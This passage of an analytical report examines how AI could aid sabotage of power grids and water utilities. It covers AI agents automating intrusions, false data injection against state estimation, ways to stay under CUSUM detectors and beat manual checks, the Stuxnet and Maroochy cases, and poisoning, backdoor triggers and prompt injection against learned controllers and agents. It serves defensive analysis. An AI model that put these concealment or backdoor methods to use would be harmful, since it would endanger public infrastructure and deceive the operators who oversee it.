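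Centrii, a security company, gives a higher estimate in a study reported by Batteries International. It estimates that a coordinated attack on the batteries that support the Texas grid could cause $12 billion to $65 billion in damage and affect up to 30 million people. Centrii's business is assessing cyber risk for energy companies, so its estimate deserves some caution. The attack would also involve more than a thousand battery units, so attackers would again face the problem of coordination.

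### Does newer AI solve the coordination problem?

Evidence since July suggests that AI can take over some of the coordination. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a program that turns a typed goal into tasks for AI agents, which carry out much of an intrusion. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI found that ARTEX lets small groups run several campaigns at once. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and energy companies were among the targets.

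The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* repeats a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that one Chinese group used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. If that is right, a single group has already reached the number of targets in GovAI's scenario. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that another widely repeated figure, more than 2,250 customers of a backup service, refers to attempted sign-ins rather than confirmed breaches. Infosecurity Magazine describes the same incident as a compromise that gave access to those customers.

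Speed could matter as much as the number of targets. In the calculation with 100 sites, cutting the preparation from six months to one month raised the attackers' chance of staying hidden from almost zero to 13%. ARTEX may lose some of that advantage because the FBI found that its traffic is noisy enough to trigger alerts.

The known ARTEX campaigns, however, mostly stole data or login details, often from similar kinds of office and cloud systems. A long blackout would require access to different kinds of control equipment, a plan that accounts for how the grid would respond, and harmful commands timed to work together. The campaigns the FBI described involved none of these. They weaken the claim that many simultaneous intrusions need a large organisation, but they don't show that attackers could meet these requirements without one, which is the harder part of GovAI's constraint.

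Booz Allen's test showed some progress on that harder part. Its models handled several kinds of industrial equipment without engineering documents and found one gateway with live connections to 14 devices. But the test covered only one site, which did not have to stay in balance with a thousand others.

Cheaper models will also spread these abilities to more people. AISI found in July that a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by four to seven months on cyber tests. If that gap also holds for "Cooling Tower", open-weight models could complete it between September and December 2026. The gap may be wider in planning industrial attacks. In Frenos's tests, the best open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, compared with about 90% for the leading commercial models. As open-weight models spread, GovAI's lower threshold becomes more relevant,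 because the threat of retaliation that restrains states may not restrain a criminal group.

### Engineering knowledge and slow sabotage

Attackers who only want to stop a pump may need little engineering knowledge, as the July 2026 attacks on water systems showed. Slow sabotage usually requires more knowledge, because the attacker has to know which small change will cause harm over time and which measurements might reveal it. If AI can do an engineer's work, it should help most where attackers lack engineers, and so help more with slow sabotage than with stopping a pump.

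This argument leaves out the difference between general and local engineering knowledge. Textbooks cover general knowledge, such as how chlorine decays in pipes and why a grid needs spare capacity, and a language model can explain it to anyone. Local knowledge includes which sensors the staff distrust, when they draw samples by hand, and how a particular tank behaves in August. A model can learn these details only from the plant's own records or from long observation.

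AI could help attackers learn more quickly how a particular site works. An intruder who has stolen years of operating data and maintenance notes could ask a model to summarise them, while a human engineer might need weeks to read them. The GPT models in the Monterrey case did similar work on government records. AA26-231A suggests that attackers were reading data from controllers to understand their surroundings, but it does not report that AI interpreted the data. There is no public case of an attacker using AI to design a slow change to a water or power process.

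Slow sabotage also gives AI more chances to fail, because every small change has to escape notice, whereas a disruptive attack only has to work once. If each change has a 99% chance of looking normal, the chance that 100 in a row look normal is 37%. The attacker also gets little feedback, because a plan that is working and one that has no effect can look the same for weeks. Models improve their code quickly when a failed attempt produces an error message, as Claude's tools did in Monterrey, but a slightly wrong chlorine dose doesn't produce one.

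Some slow sabotage avoids this problem because it requires only one change. The intruders who removed a controller's safety limits in the Iranian campaign did not have to keep adjusting anything. AI might help with such a change almost as much as it helps with an ordinary disruption, since the work is mostly reading and editing a control program. The output of one of Booz Allen's models included a statement that it could send real commands to controllers and at the same time "make the operator screens lie", which is the closest any of these tests came to hidden sabotage.

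So far, AI has helped sudden disruption more than gradual sabotage, mainly because attackers can already break into exposed equipment and AI lets them do so faster and at more sites. It could eventually help gradual sabotage more per attack, because a lack of expertise limits those attacks most. A test could compare engineers and novices, with and without AI, on a simulated treatment plant where staff take independent samples and respond to what they find. Existing tests, which use cyber ranges and attack plans, mostly score a model on reaching the equipment, so even a perfect score would not show whether it could mislead operators for months.

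## Slow sabotage through false readings and small control changes

To harm a power grid or water system slowly, a saboteur has to avoid setting off alarms for weeks or months. Most alarms compare a reading with a fixed limit, a prediction or another reading. The saboteur can stay hidden by keeping each change within the tolerance of that comparison, or by altering both of the values being compared. An accurate measurement that the saboteur can't alter puts a limit on how much either method can hide.

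### Checking a grid's meters against one another

On a grid, state estimation provides the main check on bad readings. Textbooks write a simplified version of it as:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state of the grid, and e is the small error in each reading. H is a matrix, a table of numbers used to calculate the reading each meter should show for any state. Its numbers depend on how the power lines connect and on their electrical properties.

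The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to accurate meters. It then calculates the residuals, z − Hx̂, and takes the square root of the sum of their squares. If the result is above a threshold, the software reports bad data. Engineers set the threshold based on the meters' normal errors so that false alarms are rare.

In a simple example, a substation has one line in and two lines out, with a meter on each. The unknown state is the flow on each outgoing line, and the incoming meter should show the sum of the two flows. In the table, the meters are assumed to be equally accurate and, apart from any tampering, exactly right.

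| Readings in MW | Incoming | Line A | Line B | Combined residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered anything | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Someone has altered line A's meter | 100 | 70 | 40 | 5.8 |
| Someone has altered the incoming meter and line A's | 110 | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| Someone has altered both outgoing meters | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

With a threshold of 3 MW, the software detects the change to a single meter but can't detect the two coordinated changes, because those readings are exactly what the meters would show if the flows really had changed.

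Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this weakness is general. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimated state by some error c. The attacker adds Hc to the readings, which is the change the meters would show if the state really had moved by c. The best-fitting estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

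(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual is unchanged however large c is, and a stricter threshold would not help detect the false data. In the table's third row, c is 10 MW on line A and zero on line B, so Hc adds 10 MW to the first two meter readings and does not change the third.

False readings do no physical harm until people or software act on them. In the earlier example, two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW and are each carrying 600 MW. If the estimated state showed 480 MW on each, the N-1 calculation would put 960 MW on the surviving line after a failure, which is within its limit, but the line would actually have to carry 1,200 MW. A saboteur could introduce the error a few megawatts at a time so that the displayed values never jumped, and customers would notice nothing until one of the lines failed.

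### What false data injection requires

The algebra assumes that the attacker knows H and can change every meter that Hc affects. Both assumptions are demanding, as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledge in a fuller version of the paper under the same title. H changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance or equipment fails, and normally only the control centre has the current version. If the attacker's copy is out of date, the false readings are no longer consistent with each other and the residual grows. Many of the meters are also inside guarded substations, which makes them harder to tamper with.

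The number of meters an attacker needs to compromise depends on the network. Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on several networks, including a standard one with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters. In most cases, the attacker needed 10 meters to set one chosen part of the estimated state to a chosen false value. That is under 1% of the total, but the attacker needs the right combination of meters, and their false readings have to agree with one another.

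The equation z = Hx + e is an approximation. Control centres can use fuller, nonlinear equations, and false data that fit the simple version perfectly may leave a residual in the nonlinear one. This protection is only partial, because later work cited by Liu and colleagues adapted the attack to the nonlinear equations. Liu and colleagues also point out that experienced operators may notice something odd that the software has accepted.

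Defenders can use the same algebra to choose which meters to protect. If the attacker can't change a meter, Hc has to be zero at that meter. In the substation example, protecting the incoming meter rules out the third row of the table but not the fourth, where the two false changes cancel. If the utility also protects line A's meter, c can only be zero, and the attack is impossible.

More generally, the utility needs enough protected meters to determine the whole state from those meters alone. For the 300-point network, that means about 300 of the 1,122 meters. Protecting that many is expensive, though much cheaper than protecting them all, and protecting fewer still reduces the number of false states an attacker can create. A reading from outside the utility's system can also serve as a protected reading, because an attacker who has altered one company's meters may not be able to alter the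 neighbouring company's meter at the far end of the same line.

### Adding up small deviations

The residual test judges each set of readings separately, so an error slightly too small to trigger it can persist indefinitely. Engineers can catch some of these errors with a test called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running total of the deviations:

new total = max(0, old total + |r| − δ)

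Here |r| is the size of the latest residual, and δ is an allowance for normal noise. The total rises when |r| is above δ and falls towards zero when |r| is below it. An alarm sounds when the total passes a limit.

Suppose a tank's level sensor normally differs from the predicted level by about 2 mm. Engineers set the allowance at 3 mm and the limit on the running total at 20 mm. If a fault or a saboteur raises the difference to 4 mm, the total grows by 1 mm with each reading and the alarm sounds at the twenty-first. A test that compared each reading separately with a 10 mm threshold would never trigger an alarm. But a saboteur who knows the allowance can keep the total from growing by holding the difference at 3 mm.

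*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to compare detectors against an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold. Such an attacker can always stay just below the threshold, so every detector scores zero on the usual measure, the share of attacks caught. Urbina and colleagues instead measured how much damage the attacker could do per minute without raising an alarm. They plotted this against the average time between false alarms, since a detector that raises alarms constantly allows little damage but is no use to operators.

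The method was tested on a room-sized water treatment plant. One stage doses acid to keep the water's pH near 7, and a pH below 5 would damage filters and pipes. In simple attacks, both kinds of test caught a false pH reading, but only CUSUM caught a pump that kept running while its status read "off". When the attacker adapted to the detector, results depended on how well the detector's model predicted the water's behaviour. An undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 with the best model in use and less than three with two simpler ones, but could eventually do so whichever model was used.

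CUSUM did better than the one-reading-at-a-time test on a tank that overflowed 30 centimetres above its high-level signal. With the one-reading test, an attacker could overflow the tank undetected unless operators accepted very frequent false alarms. CUSUM could prevent a spill with one false alarm about every 170 minutes, which Urbina and colleagues considered tolerable. That rate may not be tolerable for a whole utility, because 50 tanks would produce more than 400 false alarms a day. The estimate also comes from only eight hours of normal operation, long enough for about three such alarms.

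### A tank that loses half a litre a second

A larger tank shows how much a slow error can add up to. Its base is 100 square metres, and the water should stand four metres deep. Someone arranges for half a litre a second more to flow out than in, and falsifies the level reading so that the screen still shows four metres. The change in level is the net flow divided by the area of the base:

0.5 litres per second = 1.8 cubic metres per hour

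1.8 ÷ 100 = 0.018 metres, or 1.8 cm, per hour

The level therefore falls 43 cm a day, and the tank is empty after a little over nine days. How far it falls before anyone notices depends on how often someone takes an independent reading.

| Time between independent readings | Fall in level before the next reading |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.8 cm |
| 8 hours | 14 cm |
| 1 day | 43 cm |
| 1 week | 3 m |

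A person who checks a gauge on the tank each day would find the error on the first visit, but a CUSUM detector that predicts each level from the last reading might never find it. The level changes by only 0.005 mm between readings taken a second apart. Urbina and colleagues used an allowance of 2 mm in their tank test, so the deviation is hundreds of times too small to count.

The utility could instead add up the metered flows in and out over a whole day. But if 50 litres a second pass through the tank, a 1% error in one flow meter would also produce a false difference of 43 cm a day. Staff could not tell such an error from sabotage without looking at the water.

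The gauge is a stronger check because it shows the accumulated result. If the saboteur reduces the leak to a tenth, the level falls 4.3 cm a day, and a gauge that staff can read to within 5 cm reveals the problem by the second day. Slower sabotage takes longer to find, but the hidden loss never much exceeds the gauge's accuracy plus one day's fall. A detector that checks only the change since the last reading limits how fast the loss grows, but not the total.

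The reading must be taken independently of the controller. A technician who visits the tank and copies the number from the controller's display may be copying the false value. A saboteur who knows that someone comes at nine every morning could refill the tank beforehand, so visits at irregular times are harder to evade.

### Small changes to set-points

A saboteur can also leave the readings alone and change the commands. Suppose a plant's chlorine set-point is 1.2 milligrams per litre and the software accepts anything from 0.8 to 1.5. If someone lowers it by 0.01 each day, it reaches 0.85 after 35 days, and the software accepts every change. Fixed limits stop an extreme dose but don't reveal a steady drift, which staff can detect by comparing today's set-point with last month's.

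The chlorine analyser would still show the real concentration falling. To hide the fall, the saboteur would have to falsify the analyser's readings as well, and the hand-drawn samples would still reveal it. Urbina and colleagues also found that false commands were harder to hide than false readings. An attacker can choose the exact reading the detector receives but can't predict exactly how the water will respond to a changed command.

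False readings can mislead a learned controller in the same way as a fixed rule. If someone altered the readings so that cloudy water registered as slightly clearer, one of K-water's models could set a coagulant dose suited to the clearer water, and the dose itself would look normal. The saboteur would probably also have to falsify the later measurements that K-water uses to correct its doses. Corrupting the data a model learns from is a separate kind of attack.

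### Maroochy: ten weeks of unexplained faults

The best-documented case at a water utility took place in Maroochy Shire, a rural district of Queensland, Australia, in 2000. Vitek Boden had spent about two years as site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed the radio-controlled equipment at the council's 142 sewage pumping stations. He resigned in December 1999, and the council turned him down for a job the following month. Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* uses court records and other public documents to reconstruct the attack that followed.

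Between 9 February and 23 April, pumps failed to run when they should have, alarms didn't reach the central computer, and pumping stations lost contact with it. Boden was driving around the district and sending commands by radio. In all, about 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. This was about 2% of the sewage the system handled on an average day, but the spill killed marine life and turned a creek black.

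Staff first blamed the faults on mistakes in the new installation. They reinstalled the software and checked the system, but the pumping stations' settings kept changing in ways the system could not have caused on its own. A Hunter Watertech employee, Mr Yager, then recorded all the traffic on the radio network. Many of the false messages used the identity number of pumping station 14, but he visited that station and found it working properly. He gave the station a new number, so any later message using number 14 had to be false. The intruder then switched to another station's number, which was further evidence that a person was responsible rather than a fault.

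Police stopped Boden's car on 23 April, about an hour after someone had disabled the alarms at four stations, and found a computer and radio equipment that matched the intrusions. Abrams and Weiss say in one place that a policeman caught him by chance over a traffic offence, and in another that he was already under surveillance. The faults stopped after his arrest. He was convicted on 30 counts, 27 of them for misusing a computer, and sentenced to two years in prison (Queensland Court of Appeal, 2002).

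Boden was convicted, so the attribution is unusually firm. He needed to know the radio system, the station numbers and the software that configured the controllers. Witnesses said the intruder seemed to know the system better than the council's technical staff probably did.

Maroochy is only partly a case of gradual failure. The individual faults were noticeable and a sewage spill is sudden, so the physical harm did not build up through decisions that looked acceptable. But it took weeks to recognise the faults as a pattern of sabotage, because each had an innocent explanation. A new system whose early problems are not yet fixed gives a saboteur good cover for the same reason.

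### Stuxnet: damage that looked like wear

Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, fits the definition of slow sabotage much better. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) gives the fullest account of what it did to the machinery. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, tall rotors that spin at very high speed to separate two forms of uranium. Their design was obsolete, and they broke often. Iran accepted the breakages, made replacements faster than the machines failed, and built a protection system that cut off a failing centrifuge while its neighbours kept running.

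The earlier version of Stuxnet attacked that protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the control software in a loop while closing valves and letting gas pressure rise in the remaining centrifuges. Both the operators and the automatic alarms received only normal readings. Those readings would have passed a check that they agreed with one another, because the plant had produced them together. A check for exact repetition might have caught them, since real sensor readings always contain some random noise.

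The malware also monitored the state of the centrifuges and stopped before the damage became catastrophic. Langner infers that the aim was to put extra stress on the rotors so they would break early, often after the attack had finished. An engineer who examined a broken rotor would find the same kind of failure the plant had always had.

A second version, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed about once a month. In one attack it raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. In the next it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and brought them back up over 50 minutes, passing through speeds at which they vibrate. This version suspended the normal control program instead of replaying recorded data, so the stored speed values stopped updating, and any screen that displayed them would have shown the usual constant speed. Langner notes that staff could have heard the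 change, independently of the screens, if they had taken off their ear protection.

The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's valves, sensors, controllers and centrifuges. Langner argues that they must also have tested the attack on a working group of the same centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty machines respond differently. Even so, the first version would have become useless when Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group.

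Stuxnet stayed hidden for about three years. Someone submitted a sample to an online malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it. A small Belarusian company, VirusBlokAda, came across the second version in 2010. That version used several previously unknown software flaws and stolen digital certificates to spread further, which made it look far more suspicious than the first. Langner's team announced on 16 September 2010 that Stuxnet's target was the Iranian nuclear programme. In the public account, researchers discovered Stuxnet from its behaviour on ordinary computers, not from measurements at the plant.

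The code is strong evidence of what the attackers intended, but the evidence of what they achieved is weaker. Nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and Langner accepts that the problems international inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. He estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by two years. He points to American agencies that work against nuclear proliferation as responsible, and cites a 2012 *New York Times* account based on interviews with senior officials.

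### fast16: wrong answers from engineering software

A third case became public in April 2026. According to *fast16* (2026), a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, malware built in 2005 altered the results of high-precision calculation software by changing the programs in memory as they loaded. Most of the changes redirected a program's steps, but one block of arithmetic scaled the numbers the program was working on.

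The programs the malware looked for best match three software packages of the period, used for crash testing, structural analysis and modelling the movement of water. Small, systematic errors in such software could spoil research or lead engineers to build something too weak. SentinelLABS has not identified every program the malware was meant to alter, so it can't say what the false results were supposed to cause.

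Repeating a calculation on an uninfected computer would have exposed the sabotage. The malware was designed to spread across the local network so that a second computer in the same building could give the same wrong answer. A check has to be independent of whatever the attacker controls, and a second computer on the same network may not be. Grid operators also depend on calculations for N-1 studies and new connections, though nothing in the report suggests that fast16 was aimed at a utility.

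Its makers had to know the target programs well enough to recognise their compiled code and change the arithmetic without crashing them. They probably also needed to know which wrong answers an engineer would believe. The researchers found the malware while searching old collections for an unusual programming technique. A file name inside it matched an entry in a leaked US National Security Agency list of software that American operators might encounter on a target's computer. Someone had uploaded the main program to a public malware database nearly a decade earlier, and almost every antivirus product still treated it as harmless.

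The report confirms that someone built a tool for slow sabotage of calculations, but it names no victim, damage or period of use. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says that the malware was probably American and that its operators used it against Iran. SentinelLABS makes neither claim, although it notes that one of the three packages appears in public reporting on Iran's suspected nuclear weapons research. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), a separate technical analysis, calls attribution to a state plausible. That is reasonable given the skill involved, but the public evidence for a particular country is circumstantial.

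SentinelLABS says fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years. That is right if Stuxnet is dated from its discovery in 2010, but the first known Stuxnet sample is from 2007, so the gap may have been closer to two years.

### Why a saboteur might choose slow harm

A sudden attack at Natanz would have gained the attackers little. Langner thinks they could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges through each infected controller. But in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so he doubts that destroying every working machine would have set it back more than the two years that slow sabotage did. Iran's engineers would also have realized they were under attack. Slow damage let the attackers continue and made the engineers doubt their equipment and their own competence.

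Slow sabotage therefore makes most sense when the victim can replace what it loses, the attacker wants to avoid retaliation, and the equipment already fails often enough to hide a few more failures. These conditions might apply to a state trying to weaken a rival in peacetime, or to an employee or contractor with a grudge, who already has the knowledge and access that an outsider would need months to acquire.

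Most attackers have goals that slow sabotage can't achieve. A criminal who demands a ransom needs the victim to know about the attack. A group that wants publicity needs a visible effect, and a military planner needs the power to fail on a particular day. In the toy model of a shrinking margin, a saboteur who spent 40 weeks reducing the margin would still have a 41% chance of causing no blackout in that time, and could not choose the date if one occurred.

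Cost is another deterrent. Langner says that Stuxnet required a state's resources, above all for intelligence and testing. He expected later attackers to avoid such difficult targets and use simpler versions of the same techniques against ordinary infrastructure, where many sites use similar equipment from a few suppliers. The July 2026 attacks on American water systems did hit easy, standardised targets, as he forecast, but they mostly caused disruption that operators could see. Natanz was also unusually vulnerable because its machines broke constantly and their wear was hard to measure. Anyone can check the level of a town's water tank with a gauge, so even much smaller damage there would take far more work to hide.

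## Attacks on the learned model itself

A conventional controller follows a rule that an engineer can read, such as starting a pump when the tank falls to 3.7 metres. A learned model's rule consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can check it by reading them. An attacker who wants to cause a wrong chlorine dose can still lock the PLC or falsify the analyser. If the controller uses a learned model, the attacker can also look for readings that the model handles badly, or tamper with the data, software and documents that shape its output.

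Learned models can magnify small errors. Suppose a demand forecast uses 100 inputs, and an error of one unit in any of them moves the forecast up or down by 0.1 MW. If all 100 inputs have random one-unit errors, the effects mostly cancel and the forecast moves by about 1 MW. If an attacker chooses the direction of every error, the forecast moves by 10 MW, although no single error is larger. A conventional formula with many inputs has the same weakness, but engineers can work out in advance how it will respond.

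### Five ways to corrupt a model

The most direct attack feeds misleading data, known as adversarial inputs, to a trained model while it runs. This overlaps with the false data injection used against state estimation, but it exploits errors in what the model has learned.

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the records a model learns from so that it learns a wrong rule. A model with a backdoor works normally until a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in its inputs, and then it gives an output the attacker chose. *CatBack* (2025) lists three ways to plant a backdoor: poisoning the training data, altering the training code, and changing the trained model's parameters directly. A compromised supplier could do any of these before the utility receives the model.

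Agents built on language models can also follow instructions that an attacker plants in text, an attack known as prompt injection. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) traces the problem to the models' inability to reliably tell instructions from untrusted content. The attacker can type the instructions in directly or leave them in an email, document or record that the agent will read later. These instructions can change which tools the agent uses and what values it enters, as well as what it writes.

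| Attack | Access it presumes | Sudden or gradual | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading inputs | Live readings, or outside data such as a weather feed | Either | Independent measurements, or a second forecast from other data |
| Poisoned training data | Stored records, before training or retraining | Usually gradual, but sudden if the new controller is unstable | Comparing the records with a protected copy |
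| Hidden trigger | Training data, code or the model file, and a way to make the trigger appear | No effect until the trigger appears, then usually sudden | Independent checks on the output; ordinary accuracy tests rarely help |
| Compromised supplier | The supplier's data, code or updates | Either, possibly at many utilities at once | Comparing results across customers; outside tests of the model |
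| Instructions hidden in text | A document or message the agent will read | Sudden if the agent can act, gradual if it only shapes plans | Logs of what the agent read and did; a check that doesn't use the text |

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, argue that the inputs are the most exposed part of an AI assistant for grid operators. They reason that models sit in secure IT systems where staff can quickly restore or retrain them, and that commands pass through well-protected OT. Their argument is more convincing for a national grid operator than for a small water utility, since the July 2026 attackers reached PLCs directly from the internet.

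### False temperatures and demand forecasts

Many utilities get their weather data from outside companies, so an attacker might corrupt a demand forecast without entering the utility's network. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) tested this on Swiss data, using three neural networks trained on past electricity demand and weather. With correct temperatures, the average forecast error was between 1.5% and 1.7%. Shifting the temperatures by up to 4 degrees Fahrenheit (about 2 degrees Celsius), in directions chosen to distort the forecasts, raised the error to between 9% and 13%.

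The simulated attacker didn't know the model's parameters, but in one version it could query the model repeatedly, and in the other it had the historical data the utility had used for training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack could be weaker with less data.

They then used the false forecasts to schedule seven simulated generators for the next day. When the attacker pushed the forecasts down, the schedule included too few generators. Over ten weeks of test data, some simulated customers lost power on 27% to 31% of days.

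This outage figure is much less realistic than the forecast errors, and the attack would more often cost money than cause a blackout. The simulation left out power line limits, which Chen and colleagues say makes their results conservative, but it also left out most of what operators do when a forecast is wrong. Switzerland can start hydroelectric plants within minutes and import power from its neighbours. Operators might also question a forecast that was 1,000 MW too low in a system where demand ranged from 6,500 to 9,500 MW.

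Some newer forecasting models are already trained on large collections of data from many fields. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) studies three of them, TimeGPT, TimesFM and TimeLLM. It describes how false meter readings could bias their forecasts and lead to bad market decisions by a virtual power plant, a group of small generators and batteries that trades as one. If the bias were small, the losses could build up over months and look like ordinary forecasting error.

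### Learned controllers in Grid2Op

Researchers test attacks on learned grid control mostly in Grid2Op, the simulator used in RTE's competitions. Tjhay and colleagues used it to test an agent that recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines on a small network with 14 connection points. The attacks changed only the agent's observations of the grid.

One attacker imitated ordinary faults, such as missing or wrong measurements that lasted half an hour on average. Another altered the readings by up to 10% at every step. A third used reinforcement learning to find the moments when false readings would do the most harm. The researchers report that the tests were effective at finding vulnerabilities.

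The tests gave the attackers some advantages. The 10% limit rests on an earlier study's claim that state estimation can't detect changes of that size. The learned attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, which a control centre's usual checks should often catch. Tjhay and colleagues have in mind an agent that advises a human dispatcher, but the simulation carried out its recommendations directly, so no dispatcher could reject a strange one.

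*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that attacked the grid as well as the agent. The attacker could disconnect a power line at most once every 50 steps, or about every four hours. The simulated network had 36 substations and 59 lines, and the attacker could cut only about a sixth of the lines. Without attacks, an agent that had won a 2020 competition kept the grid running for an average of 62 hours out of a possible 72. It lasted about five hours when the attacker cut lines at random and three when the attacker had learned which lines to cut.

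Random cuts did most of the damage, so the experiment shows more about how badly the agent coped with losing a line than about clever attacks. A real grid that meets the N-1 rule should survive the loss of any one line. An attacker would also need the kind of access that the attackers in Ukraine had, and could use that access to cause a blackout even with no AI involved. Grid2Op disconnects lines that stay overloaded, much as protection relays do, but the experiment had no operator to take over from the agent.

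Pan and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against one agent could do serious damage to others, so keeping a model secret is not enough to protect it. The agent that won the competition held up worse under attack than the one that came third. On a scale from −100 to 100, the winner's score fell from 48 without attacks to −23 against an attacker trained on a different agent altogether, while the third-placed agent's score fell only from 3 to −7.

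More recent work has not closed these gaps. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, finds that agents still struggle when an opponent is present, and warns that Grid2Op's test networks still differ significantly from real grids.

### Hiding from a water plant's anomaly detector

Some water researchers use anomaly detectors, models that learn how a plant's readings normally move together and raise an alarm when that pattern breaks. An attacker who is already disturbing the plant could alter the readings so that the detector raises no alarm.

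Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested ways to hide attacks from an anomaly detector. They used a simulated water network and data from WADI, a test installation in Singapore with real tanks, pumps and PLCs. They assumed the attacker could already intercept and change messages between the PLCs and the SCADA system. On the WADI data, the detector normally flagged 68% of the readings taken during an attack. An attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked cut that to 12% by altering the readings from 4 of the 82 sensors. An attacker who lacked that knowledge but controlled the readings from one PLC cut it to 36%.

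Erba and colleagues then disturbed the live installation five times, for 1 to 22 minutes each time. The detector caught four of the disturbances when the researchers left the readings alone, and none when they altered the readings to hide the disturbances. This time the attacker could change every reading the detector used, though someone reading a gauge on the tank would still have seen the true level. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can silence this type of alarm in real time, but it did not measure how much damage the attacker could then do.

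The more recent *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to slow sabotage. It uses reinforcement learning to develop attacks that gradually wear out a water treatment plant's equipment and reduce the quality of its treated water while evading AI-based detectors. The paper reports tests in an "industry-level setup". Without an accurate simulator, however, an attacker that learns by trial and error would have to practise on the real plant, where failed attempts might expose it.

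An attacker may not need to fool a detector that doesn't use the relevant sensors. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) tests detectors that several water utilities could train together. It leaves one test plant's chemical analysers out of the training data because their normal readings had shifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings, far too much for the detector to learn what was normal. Leaving them out is sensible for detecting pump and valve attacks, but a plant relies on its chemical analysers to detect a wrong chemical dose.

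### Poisoned records and hidden triggers

Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, report that poisoning 10% of the training data was enough to plant a working trigger in models that find faults in electrical systems. K-water trains its dosing models on one to three years of records, so a tenth would be about 5 to 16 weeks' worth. An attacker could tamper with live sensors for that long, but it would be quicker to break into the archive once and edit the stored records.

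The damage can be sudden. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, altered data that still look like a possible history of the system can make an automatic design method produce an unstable controller. In a real plant, an unstable controller would soon make levels or pressures swing, and staff would probably switch it off. A saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would have to cause a smaller error, such as making the controller consistently dose slightly too little.

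Poisoning can also weaken the learned models used as checks. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of earlier work on power grids, describes attacks on models that detect bad meter data and electricity theft.

*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of hidden triggers on a grid. Its attack, GridTroj, targets forecasts of solar and wind power on local networks. The attacker needs access twice, first to poison the training data and later to insert the trigger into the readings the forecaster uses. Until the trigger is inserted, the model seems to work normally. Its average forecast error was only 4% to 16% higher than a clean model's, depending on the network. Two anomaly detectors did no better than chance at spotting the attack.

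The researchers tested the effect on three scheduling tasks across four simulated networks. One task was to schedule batteries and power purchases at the lowest cost. Costs were 1.3% above the lowest possible with clean forecasts and 18.5% above it with the trigger. The effect on voltage was much smaller. The average share of voltages outside the permitted range rose from about 0.1% to between 0.3% and 0.8%, depending on the task.

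In one example, the false forecast overestimated solar output, so the batteries did not store enough energy for the evening. The network had to interrupt car charging and buy expensive power. If the operator could not limit car charging, the scheduling software found no workable plan. This result is a serious warning, but it does not show a blackout, and a real operator could correct the forecast as soon as solar output fell short. GridTroj would therefore mostly cause financial losses. An attacker could spread those losses over time by setting off the trigger repeatedly.

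Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a trigger. Suppose the triggering pattern appears by chance in one in a million sets of readings. A utility that tests the model on a full year of readings, with one set every five minutes, checks about 105,000 sets and has about a 10% chance of encountering the trigger. Even if the trigger appears, testers could mistake the single strange output for an ordinary error.

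A supplier has more control over a model than someone who can only poison its data. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning from attacks in which the adversary controls training or changes a pretrained model. Someone who broke into a supplier might do all of these and reach every customer through one update. The theft of files from Micro-Comm in July 2026 shows that criminals already break into the water sector's suppliers, although nothing public suggests that it involved AI models. Utilities often check that a software file matches the one the supplier released, but this check can't detect a backdoor planted before the release.

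### Instructions hidden in documents

Language-model agents at utilities mostly read, plan and advise, so hidden instructions would reach the equipment only through people or other software. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) warns that companies are using these models to write new technical documents from existing ones, so a false statement in one document can pass into later engineering work. It also says that no earlier literature directly covers such attacks on industrial documents, so the evidence is still limited.

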